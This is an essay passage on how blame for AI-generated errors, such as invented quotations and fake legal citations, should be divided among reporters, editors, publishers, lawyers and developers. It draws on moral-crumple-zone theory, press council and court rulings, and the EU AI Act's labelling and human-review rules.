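In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives the best-known warning against blaming the person nearest to the machine. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the institution behind it, at the expense of a human operator who had only limited control over what happened.

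One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes while working from this misleading display, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude suddenly had to take over.

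An editor who approves a model's draft may be in a similar position. A fluent quotation with a link beside it looks verified, just as the light made the valve look closed. If the editor has three minutes to review the draft and can't see the model's log, their approval mainly determines who will be blamed for an error.

Experiments support part of Elish's argument. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) found that people blamed the machine less when a human driver had also made an error. But blame can also shift from a person to the machine. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), people exchanged messages with the help of AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, they blamed the AI for some of what they would otherwise have blamed on their partner. A journalist who says "ChatGPT made up the quotation"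 may escape some blame in the same way.

Elish's argument therefore depends on how much control the person really had. It is a reason to excuse an editor who couldn't have found the error, but a much weaker reason to excuse one who had the source open in another window.

### When a required review excuses a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that put a person in charge of overseeing an algorithm, such as one that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart.

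Ben Green's second, more troubling point is that policies requiring human review make it acceptable to use algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable, because they promise that a person will catch the errors. The review then legitimises the system without fixing it, and the vendor and the agency can both blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public could examine and reject that case before the agency adopted the system.

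*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A reviewer may also slow a process down, treat the people affected with dignity or give them somebody to hold accountable. An editor who misses many errors can still take a call from someone the newspaper has misquoted. But a person whose only role is to be accountable, with no real power over the result, is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

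An editor checking a quotation also has an easier task than a judge checking a prediction that a defendant will commit a crime next year, because the editor can look up what Pierre Poilievre said in March. Ben Green's pessimism about reviewers therefore applies best to an editor who reads only for plausibility and so, like the judge, has nothing to check against. It applies less to one who opens the source.

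A publisher that wants to rely on human review could test it by planting false quotations in some drafts and counting how many its editors catch. If they catch 30 percent, telling readers that "a human checks every story" would be true but would give them far too much confidence.

### Testing the positions on Ars Technica

If whoever signs an article is fully responsible for it, Edwards's dismissal is easy to justify. He knew the rule against unlabelled AI text and could easily have checked the quotations against Scott Shambaugh's blog post. But the article carried two bylines. That view would also make Kyle Orland just as responsible for quotations that, by Edwards's account, he had no part in, and few people would accept that. A joint byline would be fairer if the newsroom recorded which writer vouched for which claims.

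The organisation can be blamed because nobody compared the quotations with a public web page before publication. Edwards was also working with a fever. The public doesn't know whether anyone had pressed him to work or knew how ill he was. An editor who knew would share the blame, but would bear much less of it if Edwards had hidden his illness. Dismissing him did not introduce the missing check, so another reporter with a fever could make the same mistake unless the site's unspecified "internal steps" included one.

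OpenAI, the developer, has the least to answer for here. By Edwards's account, ChatGPT gave him a paraphrase, which is normal for a chatbot. OpenAI would bear more responsibility if ChatGPT had presented the words as an exact quotation, but Edwards's account leaves that unclear.

Edwards doesn't fit Elish's description well either, since he chose the tools and had the means to check them. His employer had a fair reason to discipline him. Whether it had to dismiss him is harder to say, because that depends on his earlier record and on what happened inside the newsroom. But a publisher that dismisses people for admitting honest AI errors gives other staff a reason to hide theirs. The 2005 committee at The New York Times had a similar worry when it opposed ranking staff by their errors.

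### A press council rules against the publisher

On 28 October 2026, Norway's press council, which hears complaints about media ethics, ruled on a quotation invented by AI (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Nettavisen felt i PFU for KI-generert sitat*). In a May article about new EU rules on single-use plastic, the online newspaper Nettavisen had attributed a remark about plastic ketchup sachets to Anja Bakken Riise, the former leader of an environmental organisation. When the organisation objected, the journalist confirmed that the quotation was an "AI-sammensurium", or AI jumble.

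Nettavisen admitted that its source checking had failed but pointed out that it had removed the quotation the day it learned of the problem. The council decided that the error was too serious for a quick correction to make up for it. It found that Nettavisen had breached the Norwegian press code's section on checking information, and stressed that press ethics apply equally to content from people and from AI.

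Other newspapers in the same group, Amedia, published the quotation after Nettavisen had corrected it. The council criticised this but did not hold Nettavisen responsible, because each editor must correct errors in their own publication. This rule is sensible for shared material because an editor who reprints a story can't treat another newsroom's approval as a check. The papers that printed the 2025 summer reading list may have relied on such approval.

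The council found against the publication and not the individual journalist, so its position is close to the view that the organisation should answer. In an undated version of its AI rules, Nettavisen accepts some of that responsibility by having its editorial managers assess tools and keep a list of recommended ones for staff. It also warns staff that the owners of these services may not have considered how well they work in journalism. A newsroom that approves a tool despite knowing this can't easily blame the developer.

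The council's main sanction is to make the outlet publish the decision against it, and it can't impose fines. The sanction is mild, but the complainant doesn't have to prove that the false quotation caused any damage.

### What European law requires now

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to label text that AI has generated or manipulated if the text informs the public on matters of public interest. A publisher can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

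The European Commission (2026) interprets this exception strictly in its July 2026 guidelines. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance of the text, and the review must include fact-checking. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't count. In one example that doesn't qualify, a second AI system edits a set of articles before a person checks the grammar.

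Under the guidelines, the exception no longer applies if an AI tool makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. That rule would cover the late "fixes" Steven Rosenbaum describes, had they been made to a news article in the EU. Under the same guidelines, the publisher should make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find, although naming a function, such as the editor-in-chief, is enough. This would have helped people who found errors in Blair's stories.

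The transparency duty falls on the organisation. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that employed journalists don't count as separate users of an AI system when they work under their employer's control. A publisher remains responsible when freelancers operate the system on its behalf. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

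However, Article 50(4) only governs labels. A publisher that labels its AI articles can skip the review without breaking this rule, and one that reviews them carefully doesn't break it by missing a false quotation. Ben Green's objection also applies, because the law lets a publisher omit the label if it reviews the article, but nobody has to measure how well the review works. The guidelines rule out cursory approval but don't set a minimum review time or catch rate. They also let media companies rely on their existing editorial processes, several of which have let invented quotations through.

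The Act's most specific rule on human review applies to a different technology, systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces on a camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum work is exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law, so the rule may not apply where a mistake would do the most harm.

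The word "separately" is well chosen, because the nurses in Westbrook's study rarely checked independently. But the article doesn't require the two people to use different evidence. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shop's security video. They had a second confirmation from a security contractor who picked him out of a set of photographs, but she knew the thief only from the same video. Two reviewers comparing the same blurred picture with the same photograph could easily make the same mistake.

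The European Union amended the Act in the summer of 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?*, the amendment delayed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, from August 2026 to December 2027. The transparency rules stayed largely as they were.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support staff in learning how to use AI | Developers and organisations that use AI | Applies, but the amended text guarantees no particular level of skill |
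| Article 50(2): mark AI output so that software can detect it | Developers | Applies, since 2 December for systems already on the market in August |
| Article 50(4): label AI text on public matters, unless somebody reviews it and takes responsibility | Publishers and others who use AI professionally | Applies since 2 August |
| Article 14(5): two people confirm a biometric match | Organisations that use the system | Due in December 2027 |

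The amendments also require the developer of an AI system to disclose known limitations and failure modes to a company that turns the system into a high-risk one. A newsroom would want similar information from the developer of a chatbot. But writing news articles is not in itself a high-risk use, and a developer can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

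### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Courts have more experience than press councils in punishing people for AI errors. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it gave him court decisions that didn't exist. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions.

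The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but federal rules make the person who signs a filing responsible for a reasonable inquiry into its contents. The lawyers also made matters worse by standing by the fake decisions after the other side questioned them. LoDuca was the only reviewer, and he signed after checking only whether the filing seemed plausible. Unlike many editors, he could easily have verified the claims, because a lawyer can look up a published decision in a minute.

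The same federal rules normally make a law firm jointly responsible for what its lawyers sign, but a firm can escape punishment. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers over hallucinated citations and removed them from the case. One had used ChatGPT, and the other two had let the filings go out under their names without checking the citations. The judge did not punish their firm because she found it had acted reasonably to prevent such errors. Sparing firms on this ground gives them a reason to take precautions, as long as courts ask whether the precautions worked in practice.

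In June 2025, the High Court in London placed more responsibility on managers. In one of the two cases before it, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also said that guidance on AI was not enough by itself and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures.

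Newsrooms can adopt the legal duty of reasonable inquiry, but they lack the conditions that help enforce it in court, where citations are public and the opposing side has a strong interest in finding false ones. Readers can't look up a private interview to check a quotation, and there is no opposing side with a strong interest in checking it.

### Suing over a hallucination

A person harmed by a false AI claim can try to sue the publisher, the developer or both. A publisher usually can't escape liability by saying it only repeated a model's output, because repeating a defamatory statement generally counts as making it. The claimant still has to show fault. An American public figure must prove actual malice, as Nicole Eramo had to against Rolling Stone, which means showing that the publisher knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. That may be hard to prove if an editor honestly trusted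 a chatbot.

Many invented quotations wouldn't support a defamation claim, because defamation law protects reputation and a made-up quotation may not harm it. Shambaugh, for example, called the words attributed to him "nice quotes". In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation does not show actual malice unless the change materially affects its meaning.

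Claims against developers have had mixed results. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl doubted this, checked it and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge found that Walters had suffered no damage and that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. But in September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order to stop xAI's chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

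Riehl was careful, as an editor should be, and did not publish the accusation, which is one reason OpenAI won. If he had published it, Walters could have shown real damage, but the most obvious person to sue would have been Riehl. Under this approach, warnings protect the developer, and a journalist who ignores them carries most of the risk. That is reasonable for a professional who can check a court file, but much less so for an ordinary reader who asks a chatbot about a neighbour.

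### What a fair signature needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. When an editor signs off AI text, the publisher has to provide the practical means to meet these conditions.

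The editor needs access to the evidence, which for the Mill Street bridge story means the council minutes, the university study and a log of the pages the model opened. An editor who has only the draft can confirm that it reads well, but can't fairly be held responsible for whether the engineer said those words.

The editor also needs enough time to check the claims, and the publisher can estimate how much. If tracing a claim takes five minutes and an article has ten claims, one person can check about nine articles in an eight-hour day with no breaks. A publisher that assigns 30 articles a day has decided to leave most of the claims unchecked. It should then answer for those claims itself, or let the editor sign for only part of each article, such as the quotations but not the statistics.

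The reviewer's power to block a story matters just as much, and reviewers who use it must be protected. Rolling Stone's fact-checker could raise an objection but could not hold the article. A reviewer who can formally block a story but expects to lose shifts for doing so is not much better off.

Finally, the editor should keep a record of what they checked. For the bridge story, it could be three lines long: the engineer's quotation matched the minutes; the study measured expectations, so the editor changed the sentence; and nobody could find the 2019 paper, so the editor cut it. The record protects a careful editor if an error turns up elsewhere in the article, and makes it harder for a careless one to claim afterwards to have checked everything.

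People might fill in the record without doing the checks, so a senior editor could repeat a few of them each week, chosen at random. If the record marks a quotation as matched but the minutes don't contain it, the person who signed should answer for it. If the record shows that an editor asked for the minutes and a manager told them to publish without waiting, the manager should answer for it instead.
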